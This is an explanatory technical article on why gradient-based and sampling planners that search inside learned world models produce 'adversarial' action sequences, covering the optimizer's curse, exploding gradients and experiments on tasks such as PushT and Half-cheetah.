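# Adversarial action sequences in gradient-based planning through learned world models

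## How a planner searches for actions inside a learned model

A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. It is usually a neural network trained on recordings of past behaviour, such as a robot arm pushing objects around a table or a ball rolling through a simulated maze. A second program, the planner, can then use the model to choose actions. It proposes a sequence of actions, runs the model to predict the outcome, and changes the sequence until the predicted outcome is close to the goal. The planner finishes this search before any action is taken in the real environment.

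Some planners look for better actions by sampling many sequences and keeping the good ones. Gradient-based planners instead use the fact that a neural network is differentiable. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, can also compute how the predicted outcome would change if each action changed a little, and the planner then shifts every action in the direction that improves the predicted outcome. This is fast and works for actions with many dimensions, but it tends to produce plans that reach the goal in the model and miss it in the environment. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) calls such plans "adversarial action sequences", borrowing the word "adversarial" from research on image classifiers.

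Gradient-based planning is older than modern neural networks. Henaff, Whitney and LeCun (2017), in *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions*, trace it to the optimal control of the 1960s, when Kelley and Dreyfus passed derivatives backwards along a trajectory for problems such as planning flight paths. They had the equations of motion, so their derivatives were exact. Around 1990 Schmidhuber, and Jordan and Rumelhart, replaced the equations with learned, approximate models, and Nguyen and Widrow used this approach to plan how to park a vehicle. The derivatives now came from the network, so they described the world only as well as the network did. Henaff and colleagues extended the method to discrete actions, such as moves on a grid, partly by adding noise to the actions while training the model.

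### The planning problem

A planning problem consists of a start state s₀, a goal g, a horizon H and a learned model f. A plan is a sequence of H actions, a₀, a₁ and so on, one for each step. Applying the model again and again to its own output gives the rollout:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), for t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

Only s₀ comes from observation. Every later state is a prediction, and from the second step on the model's input is a prediction too, so an early error feeds into everything after it. The predicted cost of the plan is usually the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal:

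C = ‖s_H − g‖²

The planner searches for actions that make C small. When the task comes with rewards, it instead maximises the sum of predicted rewards over the horizon, and *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023) describes a version that adds an estimate of the rewards after the last step. Agrawal and colleagues also count the distance to the goal at every predicted state along the way. They double the weight on this distance from each state to the next in navigation tasks and halve it in a pushing task.

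When the observations are camera images, the state is often a list of features. A latent world model takes the features that an image encoder computes from the current image and predicts the features of the next one. The goal is also an image, passed through the same encoder, and C is the distance between the predicted features and the goal's features. This distance is not guaranteed to shrink as the physical distance to the goal shrinks.

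### Following the gradient

To improve a plan by gradient descent, the planner needs the derivative of C with respect to each action. Write Aₜ for the state Jacobian at step t, the matrix of derivatives of f(sₜ, aₜ) with respect to sₜ. Write Bₜ for the action Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives with respect to aₜ. Take a horizon of three. A small change in the first action changes s₁ through B₀, the change in s₁ changes s₂ through A₁, and the change in s₂ changes s₃ through A₂. The chain rule multiplies these together:

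∂C/∂a₀ = 2(s₃ − g)ᵀ A₂ A₁ B₀

∂C/∂a₁ = 2(s₃ − g)ᵀ A₂ B₁

∂C/∂a₂ = 2(s₃ − g)ᵀ B₂

For any horizon H, the gradient for an action contains one action Jacobian, from the action's own step, and one state Jacobian for each step that follows. The gradient for the first action therefore contains a product of H − 1 state Jacobians, which can explode or shrink to nearly zero when H is large.

Backpropagation computes all these gradients in a single backward sweep. It starts with the vector λ = 2(s_H − g). At each step t, going from the last to the first, it computes the gradient for aₜ as Bₜᵀλ and then replaces λ with Aₜᵀλ. The sweep takes about as much computation as a rollout, however many numbers each action contains.

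For example, suppose the model is one-dimensional, f(s, a) = 0.9s + 0.5a, with start 0, goal 1, a horizon of two and both actions initially 0. The rollout stays at 0, so the predicted cost is (0 − 1)² = 1. The sweep starts with λ = −2, so the second action's gradient is 0.5 × (−2) = −1.0. Multiplying λ by the state Jacobian 0.9 gives −1.8, so the first action's gradient is 0.5 × (−1.8) = −0.9. A gradient step of size 0.5 raises the first action to 0.45 and the second to 0.5. The new rollout passes through 0.225 and ends at 0.4525, which reduces the predicted cost to about 0.30. The cost falls to about 0.09 after the second step and about 0.002 after the fifth.

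The full algorithm, in the form that Agrawal and colleagues give, repeats this:

1. Draw H starting actions at random from a normal distribution.
2. Roll the model out from the start state and compute the predicted cost C.
3. Backpropagate through the rollout to get ∂C/∂aₜ for every action.
4. Update every action, aₜ ← aₜ − η ∂C/∂aₜ, where η is the step size.
5. Return to step 2 until a fixed number of updates is complete.

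Training adjusts the model's weights so that its predictions fit the data. During planning, the weights stay fixed and the planner adjusts the actions so that the predictions fit the goal. In their experiments, Agrawal and colleagues update the actions 100 times per plan with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable.

Gradient descent improves its starting plan through small changes, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the actions lowers the cost but a very different plan would. The usual precaution is to start from several random action sequences and keep the best result, as Henaff and colleagues and *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* do.

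### The cross-entropy method

The two most common alternatives need no derivatives at all. The cross-entropy method (CEM) dates from the 1990s, when, as Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues recount in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020), it served to estimate the probabilities of rare events. As a planner it maintains a normal distribution over whole action sequences, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and moves that distribution towards low cost:

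1. Sample N action sequences from the distribution.
2. Roll the model out for each sequence and compute its predicted cost.
3. Keep the K sequences with the lowest cost, the elites.
4. Refit the distribution: μ becomes the average of the elites, and Σ becomes their covariance.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of iterations.

In symbols, if a⁽¹⁾ to a⁽ᴷ⁾ are the elites, the refit is

μ ← (1/K) Σⱼ a⁽ʲ⁾ and Σ ← (1/K) Σⱼ (a⁽ʲ⁾ − μ)(a⁽ʲ⁾ − μ)ᵀ

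where Σⱼ stands for a sum over the elites. Many implementations keep only the diagonal of the covariance, which treats each number in the plan as independent of the others. Because a small set of elites has to determine many parameters, some also blend the new mean with the old one. As the elites come to resemble each other the distribution narrows, and the search turns from exploring to fine-tuning.

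Implementations differ in which plan they return. The planners released with several latent world models return the final mean μ. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) describes a version that returns the best-scoring sequence found at any point in the search. Pinneri and colleagues object to the mean because the algorithm never evaluated it. If half the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, for example, their average may run into it. They therefore add the mean to the last batch of samples, so that the model scores it like any other candidate, and execute the first action of the best sequence. Two papers that report results for "CEM" may therefore have executed different plans, so *Search or Scoring?* (2026) distinguishes the final mean from the best-scoring candidate.

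### MPPI

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples, but it has no cut-off between elites and the rest. Every sample contributes, with a weight that falls exponentially with its predicted cost. In its simplest form, which *Sampling at Scale* (2026) sets out, one iteration goes as follows:

1. Start from a current action sequence u.
2. Add random noise to it N times, giving the sequences u + ε₁, u + ε₂ and so on.
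3. Roll the model out for each and record the predicted costs C₁, C₂ and so on.
4. Compute the weights wⱼ = exp(−(Cⱼ − C_min)/λ), where C_min is the lowest cost in the batch, and divide them by their sum.
5. Update the sequence with the weighted noise: u ← u + Σⱼ wⱼ εⱼ.

Here λ is a temperature, unrelated to the vector λ in the backward sweep. Suppose three samples have costs 1, 1.5 and 3. With λ = 0.5, their weights are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the update nearly follows the best sample. With λ = 5, they are about 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, close to a plain average. Subtracting C_min doesn't change the weights, but it keeps the exponentials within the range a computer can represent.

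*Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (Williams, Drews and colleagues, 2017) derives the exponential by finding the probability distribution over action sequences that minimises the expected cost plus λ times its divergence from a base distribution, such as random actions around zero. The solution multiplies the base probability of each sequence by exp(−C/λ) and rescales. The planner cannot sample from this distribution directly, so it samples around the current plan and reweights the samples. Their weighted average estimates the mean of the ideal distribution. The full method also adds a term to the weights for the size of the actions and smooths the resulting sequence.

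The planner had to be fast because its test vehicle, a one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track, needed a new plan 40 times a second. Sampling 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds each at that rate takes about 4.8 million evaluations of the vehicle model per second, which ran in parallel on a graphics processor.

CEM and MPPI treat the model as a black box that turns actions into a cost. They don't use its Jacobians, so inaccurate derivatives can't mislead them. Both still minimise the same predicted cost as a gradient planner, but they need more rollouts because they don't use derivatives. In one comparison, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) allowed CEM and MPPI 9,000 forward rollouts per decision, and Adam 3,000 forward rollouts and 3,000 backward passes.

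### DINO-WM and its tasks

Much of the recent evidence on these planners comes from the latent world model in *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024). Its encoder is DINOv2, a large vision network pretrained on general images. Zhou and colleagues keep the encoder frozen and train only the predictor, a transformer with about 19 million parameters. The encoder divides each image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, so a state holds about 75,000 numbers. The predictor learns to output the next state. Planning doesn't require generating images, although a separate decoder can turn predicted states back into images for people to inspect.

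Consecutive frames look nearly alike, so in most tasks the model predicts one state for every block of five environment actions. A plan of five model steps therefore covers 25 actions. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that the planner must choose 50 numbers when each action has two components. The released CEM planner chooses them using 300 samples in each of 30 iterations, keeping 30 elites, for a total of 9,000 rollouts.

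Three tasks recur throughout this literature. In PushT, a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block across a table into a given pose. According to *Search or Scoring?*, the official criterion also requires the pusher to end at its goal position. The block's motion is hard to predict because a slightly different contact can turn it the other way. In PointMaze, a ball with momentum has to reach a point in a maze, and the actions are forces. In Wall, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door.

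For PushT, Zhou and colleagues made 18,500 training trajectories by replaying expert demonstrations with varying amounts of noise. For PointMaze and Wall, they recorded about 2,000 trajectories each, using random actions. A plan may therefore be out of distribution (unlike the data on which the model was trained) because it moves deliberately across the maze in PointMaze, or because it pushes clumsily in PushT.

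### Carrying out the plan

The simplest way to use a finished plan is open loop, where the agent carries out every action without looking again, so any error in the model goes uncorrected. With replanning, also known as model predictive control (MPC), the agent carries out only the first part of the plan, observes where it has ended up, and plans again from there. Each new observation replaces the model's prediction before the error in it can grow.

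A planner can start each search from its previous plan. Pinneri and colleagues describe the usual method for CEM, which shifts the old mean forward by one step and uses it as the first guess. Williams and colleagues do the same with the unexecuted part of an MPPI plan. They also found that a strong disturbance can leave all the new samples clustered around a plan that no longer makes sense, so they draw just under one percent of the samples around zero to let the search restart.

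Replanning helps considerably. Zhou and colleagues ran CEM on DINO-WM with and without it, and replanning raised success from 0.80 to 0.98 on PointMaze, from 0.74 to 0.96 on Wall, and from 0.86 to 0.90 on PushT. With 50 problems per task, the PushT gain is only two problems, but the other two gains are large. Replanning also makes planning failures harder to study, because the success rate then depends on both the quality of the plans and the number of times the planner can replan. Protocols differ widely in how many rounds they allow. The released planner for PushT gets at most three, while Agrawal and colleagues allow ten and execute one model step from each plan.

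### Adversarial examples and adversarial plans

The word "adversarial" comes from image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified picture that would make a network give it a wrong label they had chosen. They found such a change for every picture they tried, usually one too small to see, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the network still labelled about half correctly, whereas optimised changes roughly a sixteenth as large fooled it every time. They concluded that adversarial examples lie in pockets that random sampling around a picture rarely hits.

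Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single gradient is enough to fool an image classifier. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. They explained that it works because these small changes add up. If a classifier responds roughly linearly to n pixels with weights of average size m, its output shifts by ε × m × n, which can be large even when ε is small because an image has many pixels.

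Planning has the same structure as an adversarial attack on an image classifier. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) matches the parts: the actions correspond to the image, the goal to the class, and the predicted cost to the classifier's score. The paper calls a plan adversarial if it succeeds in the model's prediction but misses the goal when the agent carries it out, and genuine if it reaches the goal in the environment. A plan that fails in both the model and the environment is neither, because the search did not find a good plan.

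The planner only lowers the predicted cost, and the failure is a by-product of that optimisation. In computer security, an attacker wants the classifier to fail, but here there is no outside attacker and the user wants the plan to work.

The analogy is loose because an adversarial image normally has to stay close to a real photograph, while a plan usually starts from random actions and can move any distance from them. A closer comparison is an image optimised from scratch, like the mosaic of coloured blocks that Tian and colleagues produced, which a classifier labelled a tabby cat with probability 0.99. Goodfellow's argument that small changes to many inputs add up to a large effect also applies only partly, since a PushT plan has 50 inputs and a colour photograph has more than 100,000. However, the planner can make large changes, and the model compounds them over several steps.

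The earlier one-dimensional example fails in this way if the training data contains only actions between −0.5 and 0.5 and the real motor never delivers more than 0.5, whatever the command. The model f(s, a) = 0.9s + 0.5a is exactly right within that range. After the first gradient step, the actions are 0.45 and 0.5, and the predicted cost and the true cost (the same objective measured after execution) are both about 0.30. The second step raises the actions to about 0.70 and 0.77, and the predicted cost drops to 0.09. But the motor saturates, so the real state reaches only 0.475 and the true cost stays near 0.28 from then on. Further steps reduce the predicted cost to zero. Agrawal and colleagues call the true cost minus the predicted cost the model-simulator gap. Here it is zero after one step and about 0.28 at the end.

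In this toy case, the plan failed because the planner went outside the training data, where the model was wrong. The definition classifies plans by outcome, regardless of cause, so it covers a planner that found a rare model error, one that followed a misleading derivative, and one whose model was poor nearly everywhere.

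## The view that any strong optimizer exploits model errors

One explanation of adversarial plans is that any sufficiently strong optimizer will produce them when it searches an imperfect model. A learned model overrates some plans and underrates others. The planner searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to end up with an overrated one. If this is right, the choice between gradients and sampling affects how quickly a planner finds the model's errors, but not whether it finds them.

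Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, compare planning to an adversarial attack on the model, as Tian and colleagues do, and argue that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model's errors. They suspect this is why few people planned with gradients at the time, even though gradients work so well for training networks. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, also blame "powerful trajectory optimizers" for exploiting model errors, and add that researchers often use CEM or plain random sampling to avoid the problem.

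### The optimizer's curse

The argument is easier to state with values, where higher is better. Let the value of a plan be minus its cost. For any plan a,

predicted value(a) = true value(a) + e(a)

where e(a) is the model's error. Since value is minus cost, e(a) equals the model-simulator gap, and a positive error flatters the plan.

Even if the errors average zero over all plans, the plan with the highest prediction will usually have a positive error, since a high prediction can come from a good plan or from an error that inflates it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. In its simplest example, three options are each worth exactly 0, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so someone who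 always picks it gets 0.85 less than predicted on average. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that needs neither equal options nor normal errors. Let â be the plan with the highest prediction and a* the plan with the highest true value. The prediction for â is at least as high as the prediction for a*. The prediction for a* is right on average, because its prediction played no part in singling it out. And no plan is truly better than a*. Therefore

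average predicted value of â ≥ true value of a* ≥ average true value of â

The bias depends on how many candidates the planner compares. If all N candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the planner picks the candidate with the largest error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives that candidate's average overestimate as σ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This multiplier is about 2.88 for 300 candidates and 3.83 for 9,000, so thirty times as many independent candidates increase the bias by only a third.

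Real differences between the candidates reduce the bias, because the planner then often selects a plan that is actually the best. In corrected simulation results, Smith and Winkler (2007) found that spacing the three options one standard deviation apart lowers the average disappointment from 0.85 to 0.54. At three standard deviations, it is only 0.07. Shared errors also reduce the bias. If a model overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and the planner still picks the best one.

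*Search or Scoring?* tests this argument on plans that no optimizer had changed. It uses Metaworld, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 30 action sequences per task copied from demonstrations. The simulator executed every sequence, so its true cost is known as well as the cost predicted by the world model. The paper then selects the sequence with the lowest predicted cost from random subsets of different sizes.

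With only one sequence in the subset, and so no choice to make, the robot succeeded on 45% of the 168 tasks. With all 30 sequences, 95% of the tasks had at least one sequence that worked, and choosing by true cost would have solved 80%. Choosing by DINO-WM's predicted cost solved only 50%, slightly below its peak of 54% with smaller subsets. As the subset grew from 1 to 30 sequences, the average predicted cost of the chosen sequence fell from 0.80 to 0.53, while its true cost fell only from 0.65 to 0.51. The model overestimated the cost of a random sequence by 0.15 on average, and selecting from all 30 reduced that overestimate to 0.02 without making the choice much better.

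About half of the squared prediction error in this experiment was the same for all the sequences for a task, so it didn't affect the choice between them. The rest varied between sequences by nearly as much as their true costs did, which is enough to rank them in the wrong order.

The proof assumes that the candidates are fixed in advance, independently of the model's errors. Planners violate this assumption because they use earlier predictions to decide which plans to try next. *Search or Scoring?* therefore treats the result as a hypothesis about CEM. The violation probably increases the exploitation of model errors, since a planner that moves towards plans with good predicted outcomes also moves towards plans that the model overrates.

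### An illustration with 180 coordinates

A made-up example shows how much faster a gradient finds these errors. Take a plan of 30 steps with six action components each, 180 numbers in all. The planner may change each number by at most one unit in either direction. Suppose that no change affects the true value, and that the model's error is simply the sum of the changes:

e(δ) = δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₁₈₀

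Any predicted improvement is then false. The gradient of the error is 1 for every coordinate, so a one-unit step with the fast gradient sign method gains 180 units of false value. The step needs one rollout and one backward pass.

Suppose the planner instead changes each coordinate by +1 or −1 at random. The changes mostly cancel, and their sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of √180, or about 13. Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point about image classifiers, noting that random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed set of weights.

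But a sampling planner keeps the best sample, not the average one. The best of 300 random vectors gains roughly 39 units (2.88 × 13.4). A planner that works like CEM then takes the best 30 vectors, counts how often each coordinate was +1 among them, and draws 300 new vectors with those frequencies. The new batch gains about 23 units on average, and its best member gains about 60. The best of 9,000 vectors drawn without refitting would gain only about 51.

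Both gradient steps and repeated sampling exploit the model's error, but gradient steps do so much faster. One gradient step gained three times as much false value as 600 samples, though the false value found by sampling was still increasing. The example exaggerates the gradient's advantage because the error is exactly linear and every coordinate contributes equally. With a curved error, a single gradient step could overshoot, or its direction could become wrong after a short distance.

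### Exploitation without derivatives of the model

An early case of exploitation involved no gradients. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent inside a learned model of a Doom level in which the player must dodge monsters' fireballs. The agent was a small neural network, or policy, that chose each action from the current state. As *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts, they trained it with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that, like CEM, samples candidates and adapts a normal distribution towards the better ones.

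In the first experiments, the agent learned to move so that the monsters in the model never fired during some rollouts. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving in a particular way, which does not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber called this an "adversarial policy" and explained that such policies usually fail because they visit states far from the training data.

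A more dramatic result from the same project is weaker evidence for this view. In *World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, a policy trained in a nearly deterministic version of the model usually reached the maximum score of 2,100 there, but did worse than random play in the real game. The monsters in that model never fired, whatever the agent did, so every policy benefited from the error and the agent didn't have to search for it.

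Reinforcement learning can have the same problem. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a policy trained entirely inside a world model to play a game between teams of heroes. The training algorithm, PPO, uses the model's predicted rewards but never differentiates the model. During one collapse in the policy's performance, reward inside the model was only weakly correlated with wins in real games, with an absolute correlation of at most 0.37. Kills and deaths in real games were much better indicators of those wins, with absolute correlations of 0.84 and 0.82.

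These cases show that an optimizer can exploit a world model without using the model's derivatives. However, they involve long policy training runs, which do far more search than a planner does for one decision. More recent studies have also found that CEM and MPPI produce adversarial plans.

### The reactor and the half-cheetah

Boney and colleagues studied the problem directly in planners, starting with a simulated chemical reactor. Three valves control the reactor's two feeds and one output stream, and the task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour as fast as possible. The model was a small recurrent network that predicted the next measurements from the valve settings and past measurements. They trained it on about 500,000 simulated steps of operation under conventional feedback controllers with randomly chosen targets.

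The plan covered 30 hours in 300 steps. It started from the valve settings that the conventional controllers would have chosen in the model, and 10,000 iterations of Adam then adjusted these settings towards targets for production, pressure and chemical composition. The optimized plan changed the valves abruptly, and when the simulator executed it, the measurements differed greatly from the model's prediction and the pressure exceeded the safety limit.

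Boney and colleagues give this limit as 300 kPa in the main text and 3,000 kPa in the appendix. The lower figure is almost certainly a misprint, because the planner's target was 2,850 kPa.

The optimizer had started from a reasonable plan, and the model had been trained on plenty of data. But the data came from the conventional controllers, so it contained only the kinds of valve movements those controllers make. Boney and colleagues tried only Adam on this problem, so we can't tell from the reactor experiment whether another optimizer would have done the same.

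In their second experiment, Boney and colleagues compared optimizers on two standard control tasks. In Cartpole, a cart moves along a track to swing up a pole and balance it. In Half-cheetah, a two-legged simulated animal runs by applying torques to six joints. After five episodes of training, they optimized a plan from step 50 of an episode with CEM or Adam, then plotted the predicted reward at each step against the reward the same actions earned in the simulator.

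On Cartpole, predicted and real rewards matched for both optimizers, Adam and CEM. On Half-cheetah, predicted rewards were high, but rewards in the real run were lower. The gap was large with Adam and smaller, but still visible, with CEM. Penalizing unfamiliar plans helped both optimizers, Adam more than CEM.

Adam still failed when the models had more training data. Boney and colleagues trained three models on Half-cheetah, each for 300 episodes of 1,000 steps, and then replanned after every action. CEM achieved an average return of 10,955. They report no score for unpenalized Adam because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states.

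This comparison favours CEM because CEM had also chosen the actions during those 300 episodes, so the models were trained on data from CEM's plans but not from Adam's. Adam may also have failed either because it searches harder or because the model's derivatives were wrong, and the result fits both explanations equally well.

### Why more actions and more iterations make it worse

In the 180-coordinate example, the false value from a gradient-sign step grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while the gain from random sampling grows only with the square root of that number. The table uses the same artificial error with plans as large as those in Boney and colleagues' experiments.

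| Plan | Coordinates | Random vector (standard deviation) | Best of 300 random vectors | Gradient-sign step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, 25 steps × 1 action | 25 | 5 | 14 | 25 |
| Half-cheetah, 30 steps × 6 actions | 180 | 13 | 39 | 180 |
| Reactor, 300 steps × 3 valves | 900 | 30 | 86 | 900 |

The gradient step gains less than twice as much as sampling on the smallest plan and about ten times as much on the largest. This matches the order of the results from Boney and colleagues, who saw no exploitation on Cartpole and a large difference between Adam and CEM on Half-cheetah. The match is only rough, because Half-cheetah also has more complicated motion, which makes the model less accurate.

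A longer plan gives the optimizer more coordinates to adjust and early errors more steps to compound. Agrawal and colleagues point out that planning can push the model into states that were rare or absent in its training data, so a small false gain in an early step can lead to larger ones later.

More iterations hurt for a different reason. The gradient of the predicted value is the sum of two parts:

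∇ predicted value = ∇ true value + ∇ e

The plan is poor at the start, so the first part is often large and most of the improvement is real. As the plan approaches a true optimum, the first part shrinks towards zero but the second generally doesn't, so later updates mostly increase the error. Similarly, once all of a sampling planner's candidates are about equally good, the differences between their predictions are mostly errors. Tian and colleagues conclude that the longer such a planner searches, the more underestimated costs it can select.

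In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) varied the number of updates for one decision while keeping almost everything else the same. The planner used a small network to turn gradients into action updates on PushT. In each of 16 test cases, it replayed the same ten commands, then made 4, 8 or 12 updates for the next decision and 8 for every later decision. It solved 9 cases with 4 updates, 8 cases with 8 updates and 7 cases with 12 updates.

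In one case, four updates gave a predicted cost of 19.7 and the block reached the goal. Eight updates lowered the predicted cost to 10.3, but the attempt failed. The 16 cases came from only eight scenes, though, and every change in outcome occurred in the same scene. Chen also notes that the distance between features, or the later decisions, could be responsible rather than an error in the model's predictions. So the experiment shows that extra updates can turn a success into a failure, but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

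Replanning can unintentionally increase the number of optimization iterations each action goes through. When each search starts from the previous plan, an action that enters at the end of the plan is updated in every search until the agent executes it. Boney and colleagues used 10 Adam iterations per decision and a 30-step horizon in their Half-cheetah training runs, so one action could go through about 300 updates. They blame this carry-over for worse exploitation when the agent replans.

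New observations correct the starting state but not the later actions, which the previous search already tuned to exploit the model's errors. Starting every search from scratch would keep this exploitation from accumulating, but it would also discard the useful parts of the old plan.

### Whether a good enough model would solve it

One objection is that a sufficiently accurate model has nothing to exploit, and Boney and colleagues' Cartpole result supports this. The model was already very good after a few episodes, the optimised plans stayed near the training data, and even Adam found no errors worth exploiting. *Search or Scoring?* proves that, for a fixed set of N candidates, the one with the lowest predicted cost has a true cost at most 2σ√(2 log N) above that of the best candidate on average, so the gap is zero when σ is zero, however large N is.

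However, this standard is stricter than it sounds. With 9,000 candidates, the bound is about 8.5σ, so it guarantees a good choice only if the model's errors are much smaller than the differences that matter between plans. A gradient planner also searches a continuous space rather than a fixed list, so the bound must cover the largest error anywhere it can reach. In the 180-coordinate example, checking the model on random plans gives a typical error of 13, but the planner finds a plan with an error of 180.

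*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a simple example in which an analyst uses historical data to choose a treatment between 0 and 1. A straight line fits the data accurately overall and predicts the best outcome at 1. The true outcome there is zero, so the whole predicted benefit is false. Optimising over the line's predictions leads the analyst to choose a treatment where the line's average accuracy doesn't apply.

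This is also the best explanation of why half a million steps of reactor data and 300 episodes of Half-cheetah weren't enough. Training data makes the model accurate in the regions it covers, but the optimizer can choose actions that lead outside them.

How much a planner exploits model errors varies with the quality of the model. *Search or Scoring?* compares the released CEM planner with a version that samples four times as many candidates. On PushT, where prediction errors are small, the larger search raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, where the errors are large, it lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks but the true cost on only about half of them. A planner with an accurate model may therefore fail because it searched too little.

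A model can reach a normal validation loss and still have errors that a planner exploits. Tian and colleagues found that the released training data for the Wall task contained position labels that disagreed with the images. The model trained on both had a normal validation loss, but it predicted only half of the change in the agent's position that an action causes. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large, and its final plans failed on 52% of the problems that it had solved at some point during the search. After the model was fine-tuned on corrected labels, that share fell to 5%.

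## The view that gradients through the model mislead the planner

A second explanation for adversarial plans is that the planner follows unreliable derivatives. Backpropagation through a rollout multiplies many Jacobians, and a network that predicts states well can still have poor Jacobians. If this is the cause, a planner could avoid adversarial plans by using only the reliable derivatives. But much of the evidence for this view concerns a different problem, in which the planner never finds a plan with a low predicted cost.

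### Failed searches and adversarial plans

A gradient planner can miss the goal because it found an adversarial plan or because its search failed to find a plan with a low predicted cost. The agent can recognize a failed search by the high predicted cost and search again before acting. It can't recognize an adversarial plan this way, because the predicted cost is low. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that a low predicted distance to the goal is not enough evidence that a plan will reach it.

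A success rate does not distinguish a wrong prediction from a failed search. Separating them requires the predicted and real outcomes of each plan, which *GPWM* (2026) reports for planners that use models of moving objects. In its pushing and picking tasks, CEM did not find the sequence of contacts needed to succeed. In the pushing task, the push that one model predicted happened almost unchanged in the simulator, so the search had failed, not the prediction.

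Inaccurate derivatives cannot produce an adversarial plan on their own. Suppose the predicted cost is within 0.01 of the true cost for every possible plan. A plan with a predicted cost of 0.05 then has a true cost of at most 0.06, however inaccurate the derivatives are. The derivatives can still be inaccurate enough to send the planner in useless directions and make the search fail. For example, an error of 0.01 × sin(1000a), where a is the action, never exceeds 0.01 but has a slope of up to 10. An adversarial plan requires the predicted cost itself to be badly wrong somewhere within the planner's reach, and the derivatives affect only whether the planner gets there and how fast.

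### Exploding and vanishing gradients

The oldest complaint about gradients through a rollout is that the product of state Jacobians makes them far too large or far too small. If each of 30 Jacobians stretches the same direction by a factor of 1.5, together they stretch it by 1.5³⁰, or about 190,000. If they each scale it by 0.8 instead, the product scales it by 0.8³⁰, or about 0.001. When the gradients grow this way, a step size small enough for the first action hardly changes the last one. When they shrink, the early actions hardly change.

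Adam corrects part of this imbalance by rescaling the gradient of each variable, but it can't help much when the same Jacobian scales one direction of the state by 1.5 and another by 0.8 at each step. After 30 steps, the two scalings differ by a factor of about 155 million, so the gradient for an early action contains almost no information about errors in the second direction.

Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, work this out for a linear model, sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + Baₜ. If A has an eigenvalue ρ larger than 1, and an action of unit size can push the state along the matching direction with strength μ, the steepest curvature of the predicted cost is at least

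2μ² ρ^(2(H−1))

Gradient descent becomes unstable when its step size exceeds 2 divided by this curvature. With ρ = 1.5, μ = 1 and a horizon of 31, the step size has to stay below about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

This causes some searches to fail. Even if the linear model described the environment perfectly, the step size would have to be just as small.

### The curse of chaos

Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) argued in *PIPPS* that when gradients explode, their direction also becomes essentially random, so capping their size, as engineers have long done, is not enough. They named this the curse of chaos, after chaotic systems, in which a tiny change to the starting state leads to a completely different outcome.

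They used a learned probabilistic model to train a policy to swing up a pole on a cart. They sampled 1,000 trajectories from the model, backpropagated through each one, and averaged the gradients to decide how to change the policy's parameters. Then they moved the parameters along a randomly chosen line and recomputed the gradient at each point. The gradients from different trajectories agreed well at one end of the line, but their variance was about 400,000 times as large at the other, so an accurate average there would have required about 400 million trajectories.

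The average cost was smooth along the whole line, and Parmas and colleagues could estimate its slope from a few hundred trajectories without differentiating the cost. The method they used weights each trajectory's cost by how much a change in the policy would raise or lower that trajectory's probability.

The backpropagated gradients were still useful on a second task, balancing a unicycle, where policies trained with them succeeded 80% of the time, against 47% for the method that uses only costs. An algorithm that combined the two, giving more weight to whichever had the lower variance, reached 94%.

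Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, found the same pattern in systems with known equations, including a simulated walking robot. The cost varied smoothly with the policy over short rollouts but became jagged over long ones, and the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with rollout length. They trace this to the eigenvalues of the state Jacobians, which are multiplied together across time steps to compute the gradient. The product stays well behaved if all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, but it can diverge if some are larger, which is common when bodies collide.

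Metz and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function of one variable:

l(x) = 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

The second term is a wide bowl with its minimum at zero, and the first adds ripples. With w/π at 100, the bowl rises by 1 between x = 0 and x = 10, ten times the height of a ripple, but its slope never exceeds 0.2 there, while the ripples have slopes of up to 10. The gradient at almost any point therefore follows the nearest ripple. A sampling method that compares points far apart still moves towards the bottom of the bowl.

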